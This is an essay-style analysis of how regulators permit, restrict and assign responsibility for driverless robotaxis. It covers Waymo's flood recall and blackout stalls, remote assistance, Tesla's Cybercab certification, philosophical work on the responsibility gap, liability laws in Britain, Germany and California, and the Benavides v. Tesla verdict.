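A minimum gap for cyclists won't keep them safe if the car is somewhere it can't drive safely. So before a fleet carries the public, the company and its regulators also decide its operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive. A permit can state those conditions, but no inspector is in the car to enforce them, so the car has to recognise when it is about to leave them.

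### California's permit stages

California grants permission in steps, through two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry the public and whether the company may charge fares.

| Permission | Who is in the driver's seat | Public passengers | Fares |
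|---|---|---|---|
| DMV testing permit | A trained test driver | No | No |
| DMV driverless testing permit | Nobody | No | No |
| Commission pilot permit, added to a DMV permit | A test driver or nobody, depending on the permit | Yes | No |
| DMV deployment permit with a Commission deployment permit | A test driver or nobody, depending on the permit | Yes | Yes |

A company that wants a deployment permit must certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside the domain it has declared. The DMV can also narrow a permit later, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

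Stages are useful when each one produces evidence about the next, which they do well for everyday driving but badly for rare conditions. Suppose that storms flood a city's streets twice a year on average, at random times. The chance that an eight-week trial meets no storm is then $e^{-2 \times 8/52}$, or roughly 74%, so the company would probably finish the trial without learning how its cars behave near deep water. A regulator could ask for track tests instead, or exclude heavy rain from the domain until the company has some evidence.

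Some boundaries are much easier for a car to enforce than others. Staying inside a district is simple because the car can check its position against a map many times a second. Weather limits are harder because a forecast covers a whole area and doesn't show which dip in the road has filled with water. Cameras and laser scanners can detect the water's surface but can't easily measure its depth.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

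On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit and, according to Transport Topics (2026), drove into the water. In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed. On faster roads, its cars "may slow but not stop" in such a situation. All 3,791 recalled vehicles had this defect.

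Better sensors alone wouldn't have prevented this, because the car had already detected the hazard. Waymo left the cause blank in the filing, but the way planners weigh costs suggests one possibility. Let $q$ be the chance that the water is too deep, $L$ the harm of driving into deep water and $S$ the harm of stopping in the lane. A car that compares only these two options stops when

$$qL > S$$

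Suppose, with invented numbers, that $q$ is 5% and $L$ is 100, so $qL$ is 5. On a quiet street, where the car behind can easily stop too, $S$ might be 2, so the car stops. On a 40 mph road, a collision from behind is more likely and more severe, so $S$ might be 8, and the car keeps going. The planner would slow down on fast roads and stop on slow ones, which fits the defect Waymo described.

Zoox recalled its 105 robotaxis because they might not detect heavy smoke, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. A regulator who approves a domain therefore needs to see tests of what the car detects and what it does next, at every speed the permit allows.

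Waymo applied an interim remedy to its whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio incident. It changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when those roads might flood. The company thus took over part of the decision from the car and no longer relied on the software to stop at the water's edge. This method also keeps Waymo's cars off some roads that stay dry, but it doesn't have to wait for new software.

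The April restrictions also didn't end the problem. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Those cars may have been on slower streets, which the restrictions didn't cover. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the recall report on 6 May.

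### When a stopped car is the hazard

A fallback stop leaves the car in a "minimal risk condition", which means only the lowest risk among the options it had at that moment. Stopping can still be fatal, as it was when the two Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025. A stopped car can also get in the way of emergency crews.

San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 robotaxi incidents by the time Koopman and Widen wrote about them in 2024. We can't calculate a rate from that total without knowing how many emergencies the cars passed without trouble, and busy crews may not have reported every incident. But the problem has persisted and isn't confined to one city. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, and told them to fix it immediately.

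The largest obstruction in San Francisco came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a third of the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to go. As the blackout continued into the evening, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

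Emergency services couldn't get through either. One 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city's emergency director says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that its dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders' vehicles in a "small number of instances". The company didn't say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), which covers the same meeting.

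Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and doubted that the cars' software was at fault. The 7,000 crossings support his view, since they suggest that the cars could usually handle a dark junction. The failure was in an extra check that works only while few cars need it.

Such a check can fail when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote employees, and each car has a 1% chance of needing help at any moment. If the cars need help independently of one another, about 10 need it at once, and more than 20 do so less than 0.2% of the time. But a blackout affects every car in the area together. If it raises each car's chance of needing help to 20%, about 200 cars are waiting for 20 people, and those cars block others. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who wrote about the outage for Stanford's Center for Internet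 and Society, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that such gridlock may be hard to clear if a company treats each car as independent, because staff may have to free certain cars first.

During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo also announced a software update to help them cross dark junctions "more decisively". By March 2026, the company could instruct all its cars in a regional outage not to ask for confirmation at each light, a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

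This should help in another blackout, provided the instruction gets through on a mobile network that may also be failing. It helps less with other causes of stalling, and CBS News mentions further traffic disruption from Waymo's cars during the city's Fourth of July fireworks. It also doesn't settle who moves a stopped car, a job that keeps first responders from emergencies when it falls to them. At the March hearing, the city and the company agreed that they relied too much on first responders for this, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

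### Faults shared by a whole fleet

Human drivers also do badly in blackouts and floods, but their responses vary. In a flood, some drive into the water, others turn round, and a few never set out. Cars that run the same software are likely to respond to the same situation in the same way.

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stalls for an hour once a year. If the stalls are scattered, the city has about three a day, and a few tow trucks can deal with them. If every car stalls in the same hour, the main roads are blocked and no towing company has enough trucks. The average number of stalls per mile is the same in both cases, so the safety statistics that companies publish are a poor measure of this risk. Baidu's fleet in Wuhan is a real example of cars stalling together.

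Shared software also has a large advantage, because a company can correct every car at once. Waymo changed the operating limits of all 3,791 cars on the day one of them drove into a flood, and no authority could retrain that many human drivers so quickly. But a mistaken instruction, such as one to cross dark junctions without checking, would reach every car just as fast.

A city can limit the damage by capping the size of a company's fleet. It might allow only as many cars as the company could move off the road within an hour if its remote staff went offline, and require the company to prove this in a drill. It could also require the company to withdraw cars from service before its staff are overwhelmed. Zoox claims it already does this by making fewer taxis available when its remote employees are too busy.

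### Remote advice and remote driving

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and his office published the replies in one file. The file begins with Gerardo Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a developer of driverless trucks, and includes Waymo's letter of 17 February.

According to Waymo's letter, the employees who give remote assistance don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous. An available employee answers, usually within seconds, and the software accepts or rejects the advice. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of these situations before anyone replies.

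Waymo says that it has never used remote driving, in which an employee steers and brakes, but it has built one tool that comes close. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can use the tool to move it forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. The company wrote that nobody had yet used the tool outside training.

Tesla allows more direct control, though it described this as a last resort in its letter of 26 March. An employee may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. By September 2026, Tesla had filed 36 federal reports of robotaxi incidents, and in five of them a remote operator had taken control before the collision, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarises reporting by Electrek. The cars hit a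 metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barricade at 9 mph, a tree stump, a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph and a dumpster at about 1 mph. Electrek (2026) found that the tree-stump crash, in Houston, was the first for which Tesla listed a remote operator as the driver on the federal form.

Tesla doesn't publish how often remote operators take over, so five crashes don't show that they drive badly. They also get the hardest jobs, since a car that needs help is often already in a tight space. But the fence and barricade crashes both happened within Tesla's 10 mph limit, and a car at 9 mph has about 20 times the energy of the same car at 2 mph. A lower limit would make such crashes much less severe, though the stuck car would block the road for longer.

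Delay is one reason for keeping remote driving slow. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach the employee, the employee takes one second to react, and the command takes another quarter of a second to reach the car, the total delay is 1.5 seconds. In that time, a car travels 66 feet at 30 mph, 22 feet at 10 mph and about 4 feet at 2 mph. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Companies that gave averages reported one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Tesla, which permits remote driving, gave no figure.

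Delay matters much less for advice, provided the car checks the advice on arrival against what its sensors detect. In an example from Waymo, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But a car can't check every answer this way, because it may have requested help with something its own sensors and software couldn't resolve.

The senator's office describes one such case, in which NTSB investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because it detects the cyclist, but if it is unsure whether a school bus is loading children, it has little basis for rejecting an employee's confident wrong answer. Where a mistake could kill a child, it is safer for the car to wait until both the employee and its own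 sensors indicate that it may go.

Markey's office also worries about where the staff are. About half of Waymo's remote employees work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, though Waymo trains them on local American road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States. The median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 for those in the United States. The extra tenth of a second seems unimportant in an exchange that takes several seconds. Unfamiliarity with American traffic law is a better reason for concern, but a licence is a crude test of how well someone knows that law. A regulator would learn more from the share of questions about school buses, road works and police signals that each group answers correctly. The senator's report doesn't establish where the employee in the school bus case worked or which licence they held.

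Staffing probably matters more than location. In February, Waymo had about 70 remote employees on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). At that ratio, the 20,000 cars it reportedly plans to have by the end of 2027 would need about 470. Waymo expects to need fewer employees per car, because its cars send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves. It may be right about ordinary days, but the San Francisco outage suggests that Waymo should plan its staffing for the worst hour.

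None of the seven companies told Markey how often its staff intervene. Waymo argues that a raw count of requests for help would reveal little about its cars, since they resolve most requests on their own. That is a good reason to publish a more useful number, such as how often an employee's answer changed what the car did. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash record already reflects how safe the two are together, but at past staffing levels, so it would become weaker evidence if the fleet grew much faster than the staff.

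### Cars with no steering wheel or pedals

If the software and the remote staff for a Zoox robotaxi or a Tesla Cybercab both fail, nobody at the scene can get in and drive the car away.

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. The standards assume a human driver. A company that adds automation to an ordinary car, as Waymo does, needs no special federal approval because the car keeps its manual controls. A company that removes those controls needs an exemption from the standards its vehicle doesn't meet.

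Zoox applied in August 2025 for an exemption from eight standards. The L.A. Times dated the approval to August 2026, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times dated it to 29 July. NHTSA concluded that the vehicle was as safe as one that met the waived standards. It allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years and to charge for rides where state and local authorities agree. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate and keep its remote staff in the United States. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems.

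Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab met every applicable standard. It put the first cars into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 vehicles the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining how much the certification depended on Tesla's view that some standards don't apply to the car.

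The brake standard seems the hardest for Tesla to get around. It requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and the Cybercab has no such control. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reports that, after the audit, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath by 30 September. Some concern whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls attached and then removed them. Tesla answered, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version contains no information. Outsiders therefore can't tell which reading of the law the company relied on.

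The old requirement has weaknesses. A pedal is no use to a passenger who is blind, drunk or too young to drive, and a frightened passenger who grabs a steering wheel could cause a crash that the software would have avoided. People's safety depends on how quickly the car stops, which a regulator can measure regardless of what applies the brake.

The best argument for keeping some manual control is that it helps people outside the car. If a stranded car has a steering wheel, a police officer can sometimes drive it out of an ambulance's way. Manual controls also let a regulator set a milder limit than a ban. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, the company could continue testing there with specialists behind the wheel, which it couldn't have done in a Cybercab as sold. Neither argument requires every car to have a permanent steering wheel. A rule could require that emergency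 crews be able to move any driverless car within a minute or two, perhaps with a plug-in controller, and let the manufacturer choose the method.

NHTSA is rewriting its standards for such vehicles. Abraham (2026), in *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*, explains that the agency had begun eight rulemakings by September 2026, on subjects including brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, and that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes. It published its proposal on brakes on 26 June, but according to Primary Ignition the change is unlikely to take effect before 2028. Morrison expects the first federal safety standards for automated driving systems themselves by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029.

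The order in which NHTSA changes these rules matters. The requirement for pedals does not test how well software drives, but it let NHTSA impose conditions on Zoox before the company could charge for rides. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026) points out that new designs may no longer need individual exemptions once the updated standards are final. If NHTSA drops the old control requirements before it has a standard for the software, a company could deploy cars without pedals and avoid the conditions on reporting, maps and remote staff that Zoox had to accept.

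## Name who answers for the machine's decisions

When a car without a steering wheel injures somebody, the police have no driver to question. The passengers couldn't have braked, the engineers trained the software months earlier, and the remote staff probably weren't watching. Some philosophers think such cases leave a responsibility gap, in which a machine's decision causes harm but no person deserves the blame. If so, a city might have a reason to leave some decisions to people even where machines make them more safely.

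### The argument from the responsibility gap

The argument's best-known version comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary objects. If someone burns down his own house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Responsibility follows control, and Matthias thinks that machines that learn break this pattern. As an argument for limiting delegation, his reasoning can be set out like this:

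1. We can fairly blame a person for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine may be unable to predict or control a particular thing it does.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
4. Some harms will therefore have no one to blame.
5. A society should not delegate decisions that can cause such harms.

Matthias illustrates the loss of control with a lift that adapts to the traffic in a tall building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted this wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so Matthias doesn't count them as ordinary product flaws.

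He didn't draw the conclusion in step 5. He thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, and wanted morality and law to find a way to deal with the gap. Anyone who uses the gap to argue for a ban must also show that having no one to blame matters more than the injuries the machine would prevent.

### How much control and foresight blame requires

Blame almost certainly requires control and knowledge, but the knowledge needn't be exact. A drunk driver can't predict which cyclist she will hit, and by the time she hits him she may be unable to steer properly. She is still to blame, because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. Similarly, nobody at Uber could have predicted that Elaine Herzberg would cross that road in Tempe, but the company trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, so it could have foreseen that kind of crash.

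Matthias replies that statistics can't settle who is responsible for a particular error, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that any one of them will. He is partly right. At Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week can expect two or three such crashes in that time, many of them caused by other people. Knowing this doesn't by itself make Waymo culpable for each one, just as a bus company isn't culpable for every injury its buses are involved in. A company that knowingly imposes a risk has a reason to pay for the harm. To blame it, we would also need to show that it ignored a hazard it should have known about and could reasonably have reduced.

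The claim about lost control fits Matthias's lift, which keeps learning while people ride in it, better than it fits a robotaxi. Robotaxi developers generally train and test their software before release, then send the same version to many cars. After a crash, engineers can rerun that version on the recorded sensor data and vary the conditions to see what would have changed its decision. Developers can't control each swerve, but they control the training, the tests, the operational design domain and the release date. If each car kept learning on public roads, the responsibility gap would be much wider, and a regulator would have a good reason to forbid such learning.

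Few people would argue that today's software can itself be blamed for a crash. Engineers can retrain a car afterwards, which achieves one aim of punishment, but the car feels no regret and can't apologise.

### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Human driving already causes deaths for which nobody is to blame. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss a sober, attentive driver who follows the rules but kills a child who runs out from behind parked cars. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought such a driver would feel terrible but have nothing to reproach himself for. Matthias also accepts that some losses are nobody's fault, such as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. In that case, he says, society bears the loss.

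An example with invented numbers shows what step 5 would require. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, and a culpable driver is responsible for 60 of those deaths. If a driverless fleet would kill 20, all with nobody to blame, such deaths would fall from 40 to 20, so even someone who cared only about the gap should prefer the fleet. If the fleet would kill 50, such deaths would rise from 40 to 50. A city that opposed the fleet on that ground would be accepting 50 extra deaths a year in order to have 10 fewer with nobody to blame, which hardly anyone would defend to the families.

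Driverless cars kill some people who would have lived if humans had kept driving. The philosopher Patrick Lin imagines that automation halves 32,000 annual deaths by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others, and finds the exchange troubling. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that each person's risk should be judged at the time of the decision. A glued-in windscreen occasionally delays a rescue and the driver dies, but fitting it was still in that driver's interest because it lowered their overall risk. They concede that this answer fails if the cars raise the risk for an identifiable group. If driverless cars shifted risk onto pedestrians, the fall in total deaths would therefore not answer the pedestrians' complaint.

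The gap is still worrying because the prospect of blame makes some drivers more careful, and a company could divide its work so finely that no employee knew enough to be culpable. But a regulator can deal with this by setting duties before the cars start driving, a much narrower limit than a ban.

### Accepting responsibility and paying without guilt

A person can accept responsibility for something she can't predict. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the result is random, and can't blame the coin afterwards. Matthias himself says that an operator who uses a machine according to its specification signals that she accepts responsibility for what it does. A robotaxi company could accept that responsibility explicitly, as a condition of its permit.

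Such a promise can settle who pays and who has to answer questions, but it can't make anyone guilty. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin borrow an argument from the legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch that a state must tell the truth about anyone it convicts. If a verdict declares that a person's inattention killed somebody, when she never had a real chance to prevent it, the state has defamed her. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would therefore accept a duty on the user to watch the road only while people can intervene in time.

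Crash victims can be compensated without finding anyone at fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that everyone who uses driverless cars should share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps partly based on miles driven. Every user exposes other people to much the same risk, so it would be unfair to make the one whose car happens to hit somebody bear the whole cost.

A shared pool that charges every company the same weakens the incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance, one injuring 50 people and the other 100, at an average cost of $100,000 per injury. If they split the bill equally, each pays $7.5 million, so the safer company pays $2.5 million towards the other's crashes. If premiums reflect each company's record, they pay $5 million and $10 million, and each saves the full cost of any injury it prevents. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin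 want manufacturers to keep some liability for this reason. They would limit that liability if it threatened to stop the development of cars that save lives, but not for a manufacturer that knowingly sells a dangerous car because fixing it costs too much, as they say Ford did with the Pinto.

### Meaningful human control over a car with no driver

Another response is to design machines so that the gap doesn't arise. Campaigners and diplomats who debated autonomous weapons demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, defined it with two necessary conditions and applied the definition to cars as well. They argue that having a person present isn't enough, because someone who merely presses a button when a light comes on controls very little.

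The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, not to features that merely tend to accompany those facts. For example, an image classifier seemed to separate wolves from huskies perfectly well until someone noticed that it was detecting snow in the background. A car could fail in the same way. If it had learned to slow down outside schools by detecting the speed humps on the streets in its training data, it would not slow down outside a school without them.

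The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

Neither condition requires a driver. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the relevant reasons are mainly those behind public authorities' traffic rules, along with some unwritten conventions of the road. A driverless car that reliably gave way to fire engines could satisfy tracking, but a car that ignored its driver's braking would not satisfy it just because someone was at the wheel. Limiting where a car drives also helps, since a car that can't deal with cyclists may still be under control on a road that has none.

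The robotaxi that pulled over with an injured pedestrian beneath it failed the tracking condition at that moment. Everyone involved would have wanted it to stay still because someone was underneath, but the software had lost track of that fact. One such failure doesn't prove that the fleet was out of control, because the condition requires only sufficient responsiveness to human reasons. Whoever applies the definition has to make a moral judgement about how much is sufficient. A system can also be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

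Tracing is easier to check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a gap in responsibility because no single person both understands the weapon and feels answerable for it. The same gap could arise with driverless taxis when one company supplies the software and another runs the fleet, as WeRide and its overseas partners do. A regulator can check for it by interviewing the people in charge at both companies. The person responsible has to know the system's capabilities and possible effects, but doesn't have to predict every manoeuvre. This seems a reasonable answer to Matthias, provided the company has tested the car well enough for somebody to have that knowledge.

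### When blame lands on the nearest person

Blame can also go to someone who deserves only part of it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

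One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's cooling water, and the readings it did have were misleading. Managers had also tolerated for weeks the blocked filters that started the accident. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American reports likewise focused on the pilots. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors. Airbus already knew about the problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model.

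Elish expected the same from driverless cars, and the Tempe operator is her main example. Soon after that crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. The operator isn't a clear-cut example, because she did neglect her job. But Uber's choices also contributed to the crash, so Elish's point about the proportion of blame still holds.

The human operator isn't always blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was because investigators had traced the fault to the software before the public heard about the overdoses. This suggests that officials should say little about blame in the first days after a crash.

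In a car with no driver, the nearest person to blame may be a remote employee or someone outside the car. Elish notes that human drivers repeatedly rear-ended Google's early test cars and took the blame. She suggests that the cars' unusual caution may have contributed to the crashes, though she had no data to show this.

### Legal answers in Britain, Germany and California

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself only if an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, takes general responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. She can lose that immunity if she doesn't take over in time when the car signals her to, and she keeps duties such as insuring the car. A robotaxi with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator.

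German law instead requires each driverless car to have a "technical supervisor", a human who can switch the car off remotely and approve a manoeuvre it proposes when it gets stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. The car's keeper, normally the operating company for a robotaxi, is liable for injuries even if nobody was at fault.

California has no equivalent of either role. Its police write traffic tickets to drivers, so for years they had no ordinary way to cite a car without a driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

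| | Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays an injured person | The car's insurer, which can then claim against whoever was at fault | The keeper and its insurer, without proof of fault, up to €10 million per crash for deaths and injuries | The company, if the victim wins an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product; it must show it can pay $5 million |
| Who can face prosecution | A company that hides or falsifies safety information, with heavier penalties after a death or serious injury; not the user-in-charge for the car's own driving | Any individual whose own negligence caused the harm, including the supervisor; companies face only regulatory fines | Anyone who commits an ordinary crime; the new notice is not itself a prosecution and carries no fixed fine |
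| Who must explain | The self-driving entity and the operator, to the regulator and to safety investigators who don't assign blame | The keeper, which must store driving data and give it to the federal vehicle authority on request | The manufacturer, which must report crashes and keep sensor data from the 30 seconds before them |
| In force? | Not yet in practice: the government was still consulting on the safety principles in September 2026 and aims to start full authorisation in the second half of 2027 | Yes, since July 2021 | Yes; notices since 1 July 2026 |

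The British immunity follows the principle that a state shouldn't condemn someone who had no chance to prevent a crash. The Act also bases its new crimes on whether company staff tell the truth about safety, which they can control. On paper it closes more of the gap than the other two schemes, but no crash has yet tested it.

Victims probably fare best under the German scheme, because they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Its weakness is that the supervisor could easily take the blame for failures she had little control over. If she approves a manoeuvre proposed by the car and the car then hits someone, prosecutors will have a named person who approved it. The car must send her the data she needs to judge the proposal, and her guilt should depend on whether that data would have revealed the danger.

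California's notice creates an official record of who was legally the driver when a car broke the law. The risk to a company depends on what the department does when these notices accumulate.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Courts also have to divide responsibility when a human driver and a driver-assistance system share the driving. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car struck a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

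In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla's share of that is

$$0.33 \times \$129 \text{ million} \approx \$42.6 \text{ million}$$

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled with the victims.

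In a statement reproduced by Cases of Note (2025), Tesla put all the blame on McGee, arguing that he had been driving too fast and had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The jury agreed that he deserved most of the blame but also found a defect in the car. Autoblog reports that jurors thought Tesla's design and release of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes that blaming the driver may not persuade juries. Elish's prediction thus failed here, at least in part, because jurors blamed the company that had designed the driver's role as well as the driver himself.

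Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The victims' side replied in September that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To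 Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce side with Tesla and say that the verdict could stifle innovation, as Kang (2026) reports in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability encourages companies to make safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). Both groups have an interest in the matter, but the figures in this case support the lawyers on one point. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Without punitive damages, it would have paid $42.6 million in compensation, so going to trial would have cost it less than settling.

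The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the money is still in dispute. A victim of a driverless car shouldn't have to wait that long to learn who will pay.

### Three names before the car drives

Before delegating a decision, a city or regulator can ask for the name of whoever will do each of three jobs. The same company may do all three.

The first job of the company or insurer named is to compensate people who are hurt. It must have enough money to cover a year of unusually high claims, including those from a fault that affects many cars at once. It should agree in advance to pay victims without requiring them to prove which line of code or which employee was to blame.

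Someone must also be able to explain what the car did. An engineer can show what the sensors detected, which paths the software considered, and how its choice would have changed at a lower speed or in better light. A regulator should decide in advance who receives this explanation, so that parents aren't left with blank pages, as they were after the Santa Monica collision.

The person named also needs the authority to change the software or stop the fleet, and the technical means to do it quickly. If the local manager in a partnership such as WeRide's has to wait for a developer in another time zone before she can stop a dangerous car, the regulator should withhold the permit until the partners rewrite their contract.

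A company doesn't have to name a person to blame. Blame depends on what people knew and did, which only an investigation can establish, so a company that names a culprit in advance is only choosing someone to take the blame and protect it.

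## Narrow or withdraw permission when the machine fails

The person with the authority to stop a fleet may think a fault less serious than outsiders do, or may not describe it honestly. A regulator then has to decide whether to withdraw some of its permission. In three American cases, Cruise lost its permits, Waymo recalled its cars because they had passed school buses but kept them on the road, and California later barred Waymo only from freeways.

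### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in Koopman and Widen's account belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in the city threw a woman into the robotaxi's path. After the robotaxi hit her and stopped, its software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision and tried to move the car out of the lane. The car dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

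Another driver caused the first impact, and the robotaxi had little time to avoid the pedestrian. Cruise was at fault for the dragging, but engineers could fix the flaw that caused it. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a crash. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that the old software would have led to a similarly dangerous collision once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a flaw that rare, a narrow limit might have been enough, such as forbidding a car to move after hitting someone until a human had checked underneath it.

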